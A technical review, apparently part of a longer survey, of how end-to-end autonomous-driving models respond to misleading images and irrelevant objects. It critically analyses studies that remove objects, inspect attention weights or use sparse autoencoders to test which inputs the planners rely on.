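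The cue is sensible to learn, since the lower object was the closer one in 76.3% of the pairs in Zou and Marttinen's photographs that had a clear difference in height. But Qwen3-VL-8B also had better information available. On the rendered scenes where height was misleading, a simple classifier could read the correct order from the model's internal representation of the two objects in 99.0% of cases. Strengthening this signal raised the accuracy of the model's answers from 42.8% to 71.4%. The same change helped some other models much less, and it lowered the accuracy of two of them on photographs.

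Dan tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on rendered scenes of simple blocks. In one task, the models judged whether an object would fit between two others, as a driver judges a gap between parked vehicles. In one scene, a cube 1.12 units wide would easily pass through a gap of 1.85 units, but it looks more than twice as wide as the gap because it is closer to the camera. All three models answered that it would not fit.

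Across five kinds of judgement, the models' accuracy was 18 to 37 percentage points lower when the flat image was misleading. The difference was 7 to 29 points without the two kinds whose misleading scenes were also harder for other reasons. The models were using low reasoning effort, and more reasoning narrowed the difference for some tasks. When Dan gave them ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, they answered 99% to 100% correctly, so their weakness is in working out the layout from the image. Driving models must also do this to build a bird's-eye map, though training on road scenes may make them better at it.

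In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements that look three-dimensional, about 8% of which resemble billboards. They gave depth models each whole photograph and several crops of it, then measured how much false relief the models predicted inside the picture. Every model they tested predicted some. In one driving scene, a model correctly predicted that a patterned road was flat from the whole image, but predicted an obstacle from the patterned part alone.

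Surroundings can help a vision model tell which surface a pattern belongs to. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (2025) notes that depth cues such as perspective are properties of the whole image and are hard to infer from a small region. A driving model can lose these cues when a truck hides most of the scene.

Nguyen and colleagues reduced the false relief by 94% by training one model on similar pictures. However, they did not test the retrained model on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, and a model that has learned to treat patterned surfaces as flat could also treat a real hazard as flat.

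### How shape and motion expose a picture

Two cameras side by side can measure distance without relying on what objects usually look like. A nearby point shifts more between the two images than a distant one, and this shift is called *disparity*. A photograph of a car printed on a flat board has the disparities of the board, however realistic the photograph is.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, compared the two approaches on 617 real images of printed pictures, paintings on walls and floors, and videos on screens. They measured the true distances with a laser depth camera. The table gives the share of points with a disparity error above 5 pixels.

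| Model | Input | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | one image | 30.6% |
| Depth Pro, rescaled with the true distances | one image | 24.7% |
| DUSt3R | several views | 36.6% |
| VGGT | several views | 37.2% |
| RAFT-Stereo | two cameras | 3.0% |

Matching between two cameras works much better on pictures but does poorly on transparent surfaces. On a separate dataset, RAFT-Stereo made large errors on 47.5% of points on transparent surfaces and 8.6% of points elsewhere. Stereo matching also becomes less useful with distance. With cameras 0.5 m apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the front and back of a 4.5 m car differ in disparity by 0.8 pixels at 50 m but by only 0.1 pixels at 150 m, where a real car looks almost as flat as a printed one.

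A single moving camera can provide similar evidence over time through *motion parallax*, because nearer points move across the image faster than distant ones. Suppose a real car is parked 10 m to the side of the camera's path, with its near end 50 m ahead. The two ends of its visible side are 17 pixels apart in the image. A printed car on a board at 50 m could look identical from there. After the camera has moved 20 m, which takes 0.7 s at 30 m/s, the ends of the real car are 43 pixels apart, while those of the printed car are only 28 pixels apart.

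DUSt3R and VGGT can compare several views, yet they did no better on pictures than the single-image models. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards cues from single images. A driving model given several frames may therefore still not use the parallax between them.

Growth in the image is a weaker test. An approaching car looks larger, but so does a billboard as the ego vehicle drives towards it. A video screen can also show a car growing at any speed while the screen itself stays flat and in the same place.

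A laser scanner measures distance directly, so it can immediately detect that a nearby billboard is flat. At 150 m, a scanner with beams 0.2 degrees apart would get only about ten points from the wrong-way car. Nearly all of them would fall on the front of the car, which is also fairly flat, so their shape would do little to distinguish the car from a billboard. Their position would be more informative because it would show something solid in the ego lane.

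## Removing objects and measuring how the plan changes

Counterfactual removal deletes one object at a time, but researchers have also removed larger parts of a planner's input, up to the entire camera view.

### Removing the whole view

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) blanked every camera image given to VAD, an end-to-end driving model that detects objects and lane markings and plans three seconds ahead. The version they tested also feeds the *ego status* (the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and yaw angle) straight to its planning stage. They compared its plans with the recorded drives in nuScenes. The figures below are averages over plans of one, two and three seconds.

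| Model and input | Displacement error | Collisions with road users | Crossing the edge of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, normal input | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, reported speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| VAD, reported speed 1.5 times too high | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Small network with ego status and route command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
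| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

When VAD was given blank images, its detection score fell to zero but its displacement error rose by only 9 cm. A small network with no camera input did as well as VAD on displacement error. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to the data. The ego vehicle drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, so continuing its present motion is usually right.

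The other two scores changed more. Without images, collisions rose by 64% and plans that left the road by 50%. The images therefore seem to matter for some plans, although the collision rates are so low that part of the difference could be chance. (When the same group added artificial fog or glare to the images, collisions fell slightly.)

The average error also does not show how the effect is distributed. A rise of 9 cm could mean that every plan got slightly worse, or that the error grew by 9 m in 1% of cases and not at all in the rest. In the second case, the planner would be using its cameras exactly where they are necessary.

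VAD's strong response to a false speed is partly reasonable, because a car travelling at 15 m/s can't follow the same path as one travelling at 7.5 m/s. Its fault is relying on the reported speed even when successive camera images contradict it. Li and colleagues consider this sensitivity to a single input a considerable safety risk.

Researchers have to delete individual objects to find out which ones the planner was using, because blanking the cameras removes the printed car, the wrong-way car and the road all at once.

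### Deleting road users from recordings

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) deleted road users from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. It tested forecasting models, which predict the ego vehicle's path from a map and the positions, speeds and headings of all road users. These models don't control a vehicle, but a planner trained by imitation learns much the same task.

A changed plan reveals a fault only if the researcher knows that the deleted object should not have affected it. Five people therefore watched each 20-second drive and marked every road user that influenced the driver. One vote was enough to count a road user as *causal*, and the labellers were told to include anyone they were unsure about. Both rules make it less likely that a road user labelled *non-causal* mattered to the driver. About 13% of road users counted as causal, and 24% of those had only one vote.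 Causal road users were 28 m from the ego vehicle on average, compared with 49 m for all road users.

Each model predicts six possible paths, and its error is the displacement error of the path closest to the recorded one. The first column of figures shows averages across the models. The second shows the share of cases in which the MultiPath++ model's prediction improved.

| Road users deleted | Average change in error, up or down | Cases in which the error fell |
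|---|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 m | 42.7% |
| All non-causal | 0.131 m | 43.0% |
| As many non-causal as there are causal | 0.051 m | 49.6% |
| All stationary | 0.089 m | 51.0% |

Deleting causal road users changed the error nearly three times as much as deleting the same number of non-causal ones, so the models distinguish between the two to a considerable extent. But deleting all non-causal road users, which should have changed nothing, changed the error by 25% to 38% of its original value, depending on the model.

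That percentage counts both improvements and deteriorations. For MultiPath++, the average error rose by only 5%, from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, but the average size of the change, whether up or down, was 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error. Most predictions moved by less than 0.1 m, and a few by as much as 8 m. In one case, another model, SceneTransformer, stopped predicting the right turn that the vehicle took.

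Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons. Deleting 87% of the road users leaves about five in a scene that had forty, and the training data may have included few scenes that empty. The models may also infer where the road goes from the vehicles on it, since some predictions broke the rules of the road layout after the deletion even though the models had a map. Randomly leaving out stationary road users during training helped a little. In one model, it reduced the change from 25.1% to 22.3% of the error and also lowered the error itself.

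Some of the change may even be correct. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* that the labellers judged road users one at a time, but the test deletes them in groups. In simulated crowds, where a program can replay the same scene with anyone missing, a pedestrian often took a different path when more than two neighbours were removed, even though removing any one of them had little effect.

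The labels can also miss indirect influence. If an elderly pedestrian makes someone else step aside into the ego agent's path, the elderly pedestrian matters too. The Waymo labellers did not have to trace such chains. In a queue of five cars, for example, they only had to mark the car directly in front.

Rahimi and colleagues found that recent forecasting models were already fairly robust to the removal of single non-causal neighbours in their simulated crowds, but had difficulty with indirect effects. They simulated pedestrians, not traffic, so their results are more useful for designing a removal test than for predicting how well driving models would do.

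Another limit of deleting an object from a recording is that the remaining traffic doesn't react to the change, as it would in a simulation. If a researcher deletes the first car in a queue, the second car still brakes, because it braked in the recording. The test therefore measures only the model's direct response to the deleted car and leaves out that car's effect on other traffic.

### Auditing a planner one object at a time

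The CADET method of Guo and colleagues needs no human labels. It takes a finished planner and deletes one *object token* at a time, meaning the vector that stands for one detected object inside the planner. The influence of object i is the distance between the two plans:

rᵢ = ‖ f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e) ‖

Here Q is the set of all tokens, e is the ego status and f is the planner. Dividing rᵢ by the largest value in the same frame gives a relative influence Iᵢ between 0 and 1. CADET then combines this with the physical plausibility ρ from the theory section, which is near zero for objects that could not get in the ego vehicle's way:

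PCRᵢ = Iᵢ · (1 − ρᵢ) · (1 + λσᵢ)

The last factor raises the score of an object whose influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain (σ is the variation and λ is its weight). CADET sets PCR to zero if ρ is at least 0.6. Otherwise, it flags the object as a spurious influence if PCR exceeds 0.5.

Suppose a planner slows equally for the leading car and the printed car beside the road. Both have a relative influence of 1. The leading car might have a plausibility of 0.9, so CADET doesn't flag it. The printed car has a plausibility near 0 and a PCR near 1, so CADET flags it.

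The formula can also flag a real hazard. At 150 m the wrong-way car is tiny in the image, and a detector might give it a confidence of 0.3. Because ρ is a product that includes this confidence, it could be at most 0.3 with a class weight of 1. If the car influenced the plan more than any other object, its PCR would be at least 0.7, and CADET would flag the planner's most important reaction as a fault. The formula treats an uncertain detection as implausible even when the object is real, although Guo and colleagues write that the threshold on ρ guarantees that CADET never flags a physically plausible object.

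Because of the rescaling, the most influential object in a frame always has a relative influence of 1, even if deleting it moves the plan by only a centimetre. On a nearly empty street, CADET can therefore flag an object that hardly affects the plan.

Guo's group first tested CADET on 400 simple artificial scenes, because real recordings don't come with a list of the planner's faults. They wrote a planner that brakes for genuine hazards but also has two planted faults: it brakes for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunshine. The table compares CADET with simpler rules. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were planted faults, and recall is the share of planted faults that the rule flagged.

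| What the rule flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential and implausible objects (CADET) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Influential objects | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Implausible objects | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Objects whose influence varies between conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The simpler rules fail in different cases. A rule based on influence alone flags correct behaviour, because the planner should respond strongly to a pedestrian in its lane. A rule based on implausibility alone flags every tree, including those the planner ignores. The rule based on conditions detects the billboards but misses the mailboxes, because the planner brakes for mailboxes in any weather. This is the problem of coincidences without exceptions described in the theory section.

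The test suits CADET's assumptions because its genuine hazards are vehicles and pedestrians that could reach the ego vehicle, and its planted faults are nearly all objects off to the side. It contains nothing like the stopped car at the pedestrian crossing, which the plausibility formula wrongly rejects. F1 also depends on how serious the planted faults are, and it fell to 0.61 when they were weaker.

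### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a trained end-to-end driving model, on 81 frames from nuScenes containing 4,016 detected objects. They deleted each object by setting its token to zero and reran only the planning stage. Influence is the resulting change in the plan as a fraction of the plan, so 0.046 means a 4.6% change.

| Objects | Average influence |
|---|---|
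| Physically relevant (ρ of 0.6 or more) | 0.046 |
| Physically irrelevant (ρ below 0.2) | 0.005 |
| Most influential irrelevant object in each frame | 0.048 |

On average, a relevant object had about 9.5 times the influence of an irrelevant one, which is good evidence that SparseDrive mostly responds to objects in or near its path. Guo's group also concludes from the last row that in some frames the planner relies as heavily on an irrelevant object as on a relevant one.

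This second conclusion compares a maximum with an average. A frame has about 50 objects, roughly 40 of them irrelevant, and the largest of 40 values will be far above their average even when no object is unusual. For example, if the influences of irrelevant objects followed an exponential distribution with an average of 0.005, the largest of 40 would be about 0.021. The measured maximum of 0.048 is more than twice that, so a few irrelevant objects probably have an unusually large effect, but much of the gap between 0.005 and 0.048 comes from picking the largest value.

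The relevant objects had no comparable advantage. In one analysis, the group counted only 64 of them, fewer than one per frame, so a frame rarely had several from which to take a maximum. A fairer test would draw one irrelevant object at random for each relevant one, or measure how often the top object in a frame is irrelevant.

Another comparison in the same work has this problem more severely. The flagged objects had an average influence of 0.056, against 0.041 for the relevant ones, and Guo's group calls this "a direct internal signature of causal confusion". But CADET flags objects partly because their influence is high, so their average influence would be high in almost any planner.

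The combined effect of many irrelevant objects may be more important. When Guo's group deleted all of them at once, the plan changed by about 11% on their scale, more than twice the effect of deleting an average relevant object. As with the forecasting models, the model could be reacting to an unnaturally empty scene. It could also depend slightly on each of many objects, which a test of one object at a time would miss. The researchers plan to add a test for groups of objects.

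### Masking objects or retraining the planner

CADET can also mask the flagged tokens while the planner is running, so that they no longer affect the plan. In the artificial scene where this had the largest effect, the planner braked for three irrelevant objects and covered 23.0 m. With those objects masked, it covered 35.9 m on a clear road.

Masking helped SparseDrive much less. It removed 1.6 objects per frame, and the displacement error rose from 0.89 m to 0.96 m. A stability score, which measures how little the plan changes when all irrelevant objects are deleted, rose from 0.887 to 0.896. Guo and colleagues warn that this score is biased in the method's favor, because masking and scoring use the same plausibility value to choose which objects to remove. If masking has already removed an object, deleting it again can't change the plan. For this reason, a rule that masked every implausible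 object got a perfect 1.00 in the artificial scenes.

They take the small change in displacement error as evidence that this error can't measure whether a planner relies on the right objects. But the masked objects may have given SparseDrive useful information about the road or the traffic, so that removing them made the plans slightly worse. The data fit both explanations equally well, and choosing between them would require knowing which objects were truly irrelevant in those 81 frames.

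The audit also ran SparseDrive without its usual memory, clearing it before every frame. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists a displacement error of 0.61 m for SparseDrive on the full nuScenes validation set, compared with 0.89 m in the audit. The audit's smaller set of frames may explain part of the difference, but a planner without memory may well depend on different objects.

Tang's group retrains the planner instead of masking its input. They are concerned that a planner can learn false links between the surroundings and how it should drive. For example, if other vehicles brake mostly at junctions in the training data, the planner may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one, and react too slowly to a braking vehicle elsewhere.

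They first run a trained VAD model over the training data and sort its tokens into typical contexts: ten for objects, three for map elements and six for moving road users. They then add components that estimate how much of each token is predictable from these contexts and subtract part of it, and retrain the whole network from scratch.

The retrained model had a lower displacement error than the small version of VAD it is based on (0.54 m against 0.74 m) and fewer collisions (0.11% against 0.44%). On turns, its error was 0.69 m against 1.07 m. These are open-loop scores on nuScenes, the kind that a network without camera input can match, so they are weak evidence that the model now responds to the right objects.

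Tang and colleagues also repeated the test with a false speed. The numbers are displacement errors.

| Reported speed | Small VAD | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Halved | 3.80 m | 2.84 m |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m |

The retrained model is clearly less affected than the original by an unrealistic reported speed of 100 m/s. But when the reported speed is zero, its error is still about nine times its normal value, as is the original's. Retraining therefore reduced the model's dependence on ego status, but most of that dependence remains for more ordinary errors in the reported speed.

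Masking works on a finished planner and needs little computation, but it can only remove objects that the detector lists and the plausibility formula rejects. Retraining can change how the model uses everything in the scene, including the map, but it took 60 passes through the training data on eight graphics processors. Its contexts come from the same recordings that contain the false links, so it can't correct a false link that has no exceptions in those recordings. Running CADET's deletions on VAD before and after Tang's retraining would show directly whether irrelevant objects had lost influence.

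Neither approach would help much with the wrong-way car at 150 m. VAD and its retrained version cover a 60 by 30 m area around the ego vehicle that extends at most 30 m ahead. At a closing speed of 60 m/s, the car would enter that area half a second before impact.

### Painting objects out of the picture

Deleting a token tests the planning stage but leaves the camera image unchanged. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, edited the image. They tested Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on 210 scenes from nuScenes. From each scene they took the front-camera frame with the most objects. A detector found the objects, a second model traced their outlines, and an image generator replaced one object at a time with plausible background. This produced 3,062 edited images.

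Alpamayo 1 generates several possible paths at random for each image. The researchers averaged these into one path and measured the displacement between the average paths for the original and the edited image. They call this displacement the average deviation. They repeated the experiment with three *random seeds*, the numbers that determine the random choices.

| Object removed | Number | Mean deviation | Middle half of deviations | Share ranked first in their scene |
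|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 0.09–0.76 m | 19.1% |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 0.12–1.00 m | 0% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 0.09–0.70 m | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 0.07–0.62 m | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 0.06–0.64 m | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 m | 0.06–0.57 m | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 0.05–0.39 m | 5.0% |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 m | 0.03–0.32 m | 0% |

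The differences between classes are smaller than those within them. Many of the cars were probably parked or in other lanes, so a sound planner would produce a low average for cars. A high average for fire hydrants is harder to justify, but it is based on only 17 hydrants.

For comparison with the last column, an object chosen at random would rank first 6.9% of the time, since there are 210 first places for 3,062 objects. Traffic lights and people are barely above that. Buses and trucks are well above it, which makes sense if they block the road ahead. But they also cover more of the image, so removing them changes more pixels, and Panda's group found that objects with a larger area tended to cause a larger deviation. Painting over a patch of empty road of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from the editing.

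The traffic light result is the most relevant to context. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 m on average and removing a green one by only 0.23 m, although the two belong to the same class and differ only in colour. A planner that accounted for what the lights mean should behave this way, because removing a red light takes away a reason to wait, while removing a green one usually leaves the vehicle free to continue.

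But the comparison covers only 119 of the 531 lights, those whose colour a simple program could determine. The red and green lights also come from different scenes, which may differ in traffic or in the ego vehicle's speed. And the 0.76 m deviation has no direction, so it could mean that the planner drove on once the red light was gone, which would support the explanation, or that it braked harder. Changing the colour of a light within one image would be a better test.

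Panda and colleagues also describe responses that look wrong. In one scene, a tennis racket had more influence than any other object. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the ego vehicle's path. They suggest that such cases are "the rule, not the exception" and that the model processes the scene as a whole instead of tracking the most dangerous object.

The rare classes, which include the racket, stop signs, benches and potted plants, contain 66 objects. These objects would rank first four or five times by chance. They ranked first three times, two of them for stop signs, so the racket's ranking is weak evidence of anything specific to rackets.

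The rankings are unstable. Of the objects among the top three in their scene, 39.7% stayed there when the seed changed. In a scene with 15 objects, chance alone would keep 20% of the top three objects there for one further run and 4% for two, so the rankings contain some information. But they are too unreliable to support a claim about a single pedestrian or racket.

The same applies to the finding that one object usually stands out. The most influential object in a scene was on average 2.4 standard deviations above the scene's mean influence. The largest of 15 random values from an exponential distribution is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the maximum would produce roughly this gap by itself.

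Panda's group also reports that removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the recorded one in 49.3% of cases, and takes this as a sign that the model isn't simply following the most safety-critical object. If removals shifted the path in random directions, about half of them would bring it closer. With 2,975 removals, that share would vary by about one percentage point by chance alone, so 49.3% is no evidence of a harmful dependence. Roelofs and colleagues found a similar share, 49.6%, when they deleted a few irrelevant road users.

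The test conditions limit the result further. Alpamayo 1 received one still image from the front camera, with the images from all its other cameras set to zero. It still had the ego vehicle's recent motion, but no video showing whether a pedestrian was walking or standing. The objects that most affect its plan may be different when it receives video from all its cameras.

Removing one object at a time can also give low scores to two red lights and a person on the crossing, because the remaining objects still require the vehicle to stop, as described earlier for the T-junction. Removing objects in pairs would help, but a scene with 15 objects has 105 pairs, so 210 such scenes would need about 22,000 edited images. Removing meaningful groups, such as all the red lights that apply to the ego lane, would require fewer images.

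### How far the plan moves by itself

The removal definition of relevance depends on knowing the planner's background noise. For a model that samples its paths at random, a researcher can measure this noise by running the unedited image twice with different seeds and calculating the deviation between the two average paths. A deviation of 0.35 m after removing a car is within the noise if those two paths differ by 0.4 m, but it is a clear response if they differ by only 0.02 m.

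Panda and colleagues report no such comparison for Alpamayo 1. Their three seeds show how much the rankings vary, but not how far the path moves when nothing has changed. In the table, a quarter of the cars caused a deviation of 5 cm or less, so the noise must be small in at least some scenes, perhaps those in which the ego vehicle is standing still. It could be much larger at a junction where some of the sampled paths wait and others drive on, because a small change in how many wait would move the average path a long way. Each scene therefore needs its own noise measurement.

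Using the same seed for the original and edited images reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it, because even a harmless change to a few pixels can switch a sampled path from waiting to driving on.

If a planner always returns the same plan for the same input, repeating a run can't show how noisy the measurement is. The noise has to be estimated from edits that should make no difference, such as repainting a patch of sky or setting the token of a very low-confidence detection to zero. These edits also show how much the method itself disturbs the plan. A token of zeros may be unlike anything the planner received in training, and some of the influence that CADET measured in SparseDrive could be a reaction to that unfamiliar input.

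### When the explanation changes but the path does not follow it

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, and removing objects can test both the reasoning and the path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), researchers removed objects from the input and checked by hand whether the new reasoning still mentioned them. The new reasoning never treated a removed object as present or as a reason to act. This is encouraging because a model could have produced the usual explanation for a busy street regardless of what was on it.

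The path didn't always match the new reasoning. For example, a model might stop mentioning a pedestrian and describe the road as clear, yet still plan to slow down. So a change in both outputs doesn't by itself show that one follows from the other. A test has to compare the action recommended in the reasoning with the planned path, for example by checking which way the path moves sideways. If the two don't match, a researcher who asked the model which objects mattered could get a sensible answer that didn't describe its driving.

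## What can be read from inside driving models

Deleting objects one at a time takes an extra run of the planner for each object, and a model's written reasoning may not match the path it plans. Researchers have therefore also examined the numbers a network computes between its input and its plan.

These numbers can support claims of different strength about, for example, the heading of the wrong-way car. The heading is *present* if the network's internal state depends on it. It is *decodable* if a researcher has a method for recovering it from that state. It is *used* if changing only that part of the state changes the plan. A network can contain information that nobody has found a way to decode, and decodable information may have no effect on the plan.

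### Attention as an explanation

Attention weights are the easiest internal numbers to obtain, because a transformer computes them anyway. When the network updates a token, it gives each input token a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and mixes the tokens' contributions in these proportions. A large weight on an object token therefore looks like evidence that the plan depends on that object.

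Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained an early end-to-end model to steer from a single camera, using about 16 hours of recorded driving. The model weighted 200 regions of each image, and Kim and Canny presented the resulting maps as suitable explanations of its behaviour. But they called some highlighted regions spurious. Trees and bushes, for instance, could get high weights where road signs often stand. They therefore treated the highlighted regions as candidates, blacked out each one in turn, and kept only those that affected the steering prediction.

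*PlanT* (2022), which describes the predecessor of PlanT 2.0, relied on attention more directly. It added up each object's attention weights and treated the object with the highest total as the most relevant. In a test of this ranking, a rule-based program drove using only the top-ranked object at each moment. The program reached a relative driving score of 96.8, where 100 presumably means driving as well as with all objects. The highest weight sometimes went to a vehicle very close behind the ego vehicle instead of to the relevant object.

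The test shows that attention often selects the object that a competent driver would need, but not that PlanT's own plan depends on that object. If PlanT gave a braking car the highest weight but failed to slow down, the rule-based program would still brake, and the test would count the ranking as a success.

An object's weight can be a misleading measure of its effect, which also depends on what the object's token contributes. Suppose a parked car has a weight of 0.6 and its token contributes −0.1 m/s to the planned speed before weighting, while a pedestrian has a weight of 0.1 and a contribution of −20 m/s. The parked car lowers the speed by 0.06 m/s and the pedestrian lowers it by 2 m/s, although the car's weight is six times the pedestrian's. In a real network, the contributions are vectors, and later layers can amplify them or cancel them out.

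### Attention in PlanT 2.0

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared attention with counterfactual removal in over 80,000 simulated scenes. PlanT 2.0 suits this comparison because it turns each object's box into one token, which a researcher can delete cleanly. The tokens pass through eight transformer layers, each with eight attention heads that compute separate sets of weights. The model outputs eight future positions a quarter of a second apart and a path of 20 points one metre apart. The third and fourth positions determine the planned speed, and the path determines the steering.

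Lusvarghi and Gozalvez combined the attention weights in three ways:

- *Last* averages the eight heads of the final layer.
- *Sum* adds the weights from all 64 heads, as in the original PlanT.
- *Rollout* multiplies the weights from layer to layer, and also accounts for the part of each token that a layer passes on unchanged.

They measured an object's relevance R by deleting it and recording the change in planned speed, Δv, and the displacement error between the two paths, ADE:

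R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

An object is relevant if R is greater than 1. The two constants are noise floors. PlanT 2.0's plan changes with the order of the objects in its input, even though that order carries no information about the road. In 99% of cases, the plan changed by no more than 2.0 m/s in speed and 1.5 m in path.

These minimum thresholds exclude many ordinary responses. The planned speed is calculated from positions 0.75 and 1 s ahead, so an object counts as irrelevant if it makes the ego vehicle brake at less than about 2.3 m/s². The braking of about 1.5 m/s² in the earlier T-junction test would change the speed by only 1.3 m/s. Moving the whole path one metre sideways to pass a cyclist would not count either. The two cars in the ego lane of the motorway scene would not be in the input, because it extends at most 100 m ahead.

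Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ranked objects by attention score, found the first object whose score was more than β times the next one's, and selected it and all those above it. For *Sum*, the table gives this rule's best recall, at β = 1.1, and its best precision, at β = 2.0, so no single setting achieved both.

| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object selected |
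|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, single lane | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

On a straight single-lane road, attention nearly always identified the one relevant object. But when one object had more than twice the attention of any other, deleting it altered the plan enough to count as a change in only 27.9% of cases.

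Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that training explains this. PDM-lite, the rule-based expert that PlanT 2.0 learned to copy, sets its speed from the distance and relative speed of the object ahead. To copy it, the planner needs information about the car ahead even when the right response is to carry on. A human driver who checks a mirror and stays in lane has also gathered information without changing course. (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez name relative speed as one thing that decides whether the car ahead matters, although speed isn't among the properties they list for an object token.)

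In one intersection scene, attention selected a car directly ahead that was already leaving the junction. It failed to select another car that was crossing the ego vehicle's path.

Some of the low figures may come from the method. An object that makes the planner slow by 1.5 m/s has a real effect, but selecting it counts as a false alarm. Removal also misses pairs of vehicles like those at the T-junction, so selecting them lowers precision. With β at 1.1, the rule stops as soon as one score is more than 10% above the next, so it will often select only one object. When it does so in a scene with two relevant objects, recall cannot exceed 50%, and the measured 48% is close to that limit. Checking whether the second relevant object usually ranks second would show whether the low recall comes from attention or from the stopping rule.

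The attention score also adds up weights for 22 outputs, 20 for steering and two for speed. On a straight single-lane road, an object mostly affects speed, so a fairer test would compare the attention of the speed outputs with the change in speed. The results are still good evidence that a high attention score doesn't establish that an object affects the plan.

### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

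Attention weights show which tokens the network mixes, but not what information passes between them. That information is hard to read because a single number in a token often responds to several unrelated things. A network can store more features than a token has numbers by giving each feature its own direction, which is a particular combination of many numbers.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that looks for such directions. It approximates an internal vector x as

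x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in this vector. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while limiting how many strengths are above zero. Researchers then name a feature, for example "car ahead", by inspecting the scenes in which it is strongest.

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) used sparse autoencoders on GTRS and iPad, two end-to-end models that rate candidate paths and choose the best one. They inserted the autoencoder just before the rating stage, so each candidate path has its own set of active features. For GTRS they chose a version with 256 features, at most 64 of which are active at once.

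Several features were active when a car was ahead, but they differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. A planner could discard the colour under the control criterion, so GTRS apparently keeps more information than it needs. Another feature was active at yellow road markings for left turns. In one scene it was strongly active but lowered the rating of the chosen path, which went straight on. A feature's strength therefore doesn't show how it affects the rating.

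Motzkus and Bernhard measured that effect by setting a feature to its average strength and recording how the ratings changed. GTRS has separate outputs for collisions, progress, staying on the road, traffic lights and other parts of the driving score. The car-ahead features affected all of them. Their effect on the collision outputs was much larger for candidate paths likely to hit the car ahead than for the best-rated paths, which avoid it. This is encouraging because it suggests that GTRS relates the car's position to the path it is rating.

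The analysis used only the ten scenes in which each feature was strongest, and it covered only features shortlisted by a faster estimate. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that this kind of estimate was reliable for one robot-control model but not for another, so the shortlist could have missed important features.

One of the car-ahead features, number 58, also affected the traffic-light output. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, since a car close ahead often means that the ego vehicle is approaching a junction or a light. The dependence could cause a mistake if the car ahead ran a red light. It could also help when a truck hides a red light from the camera, because the truck stopping is still evidence of the light. Changing the colour of a visible light while leaving the car in place would show whether the output follows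 the light itself.

### Switching features off

Motzkus and Bernhard then set three features to zero and scored GTRS again on NAVSIM. This benchmark is built from recorded drives, and higher scores are better. They chose feature 177 because it negatively influenced several outputs, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it.

| Measure | With the autoencoder | With three features switched off |
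|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the correct direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Inserting the autoencoder lowered the overall score, which then rose by 0.096. The net gain over the unmodified model, which scored 0.524, was 0.069.

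It is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to new scenes. The scores come from the NAVSIM evaluation data, and Motzkus and Bernhard do not mention using separate scenes to choose the three features. If they chose the features on the same data, the reported gain is probably too high. This risk is limited because they chose the features by their influence inside GTRS rather than by trying many combinations and keeping the one that scored best.

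The choice of autoencoder also affects the score considerably. Five versions of the same basic type, with no features switched off, scored between 0.418 and 0.552. The highest of these scores is above the unmodified model's, even though an autoencoder only approximates the original vectors. The modified GTRS beat all five, but the score can evidently change by several hundredths even when no harmful feature is removed. Many trials, each switching off three randomly chosen features, would give a better baseline.

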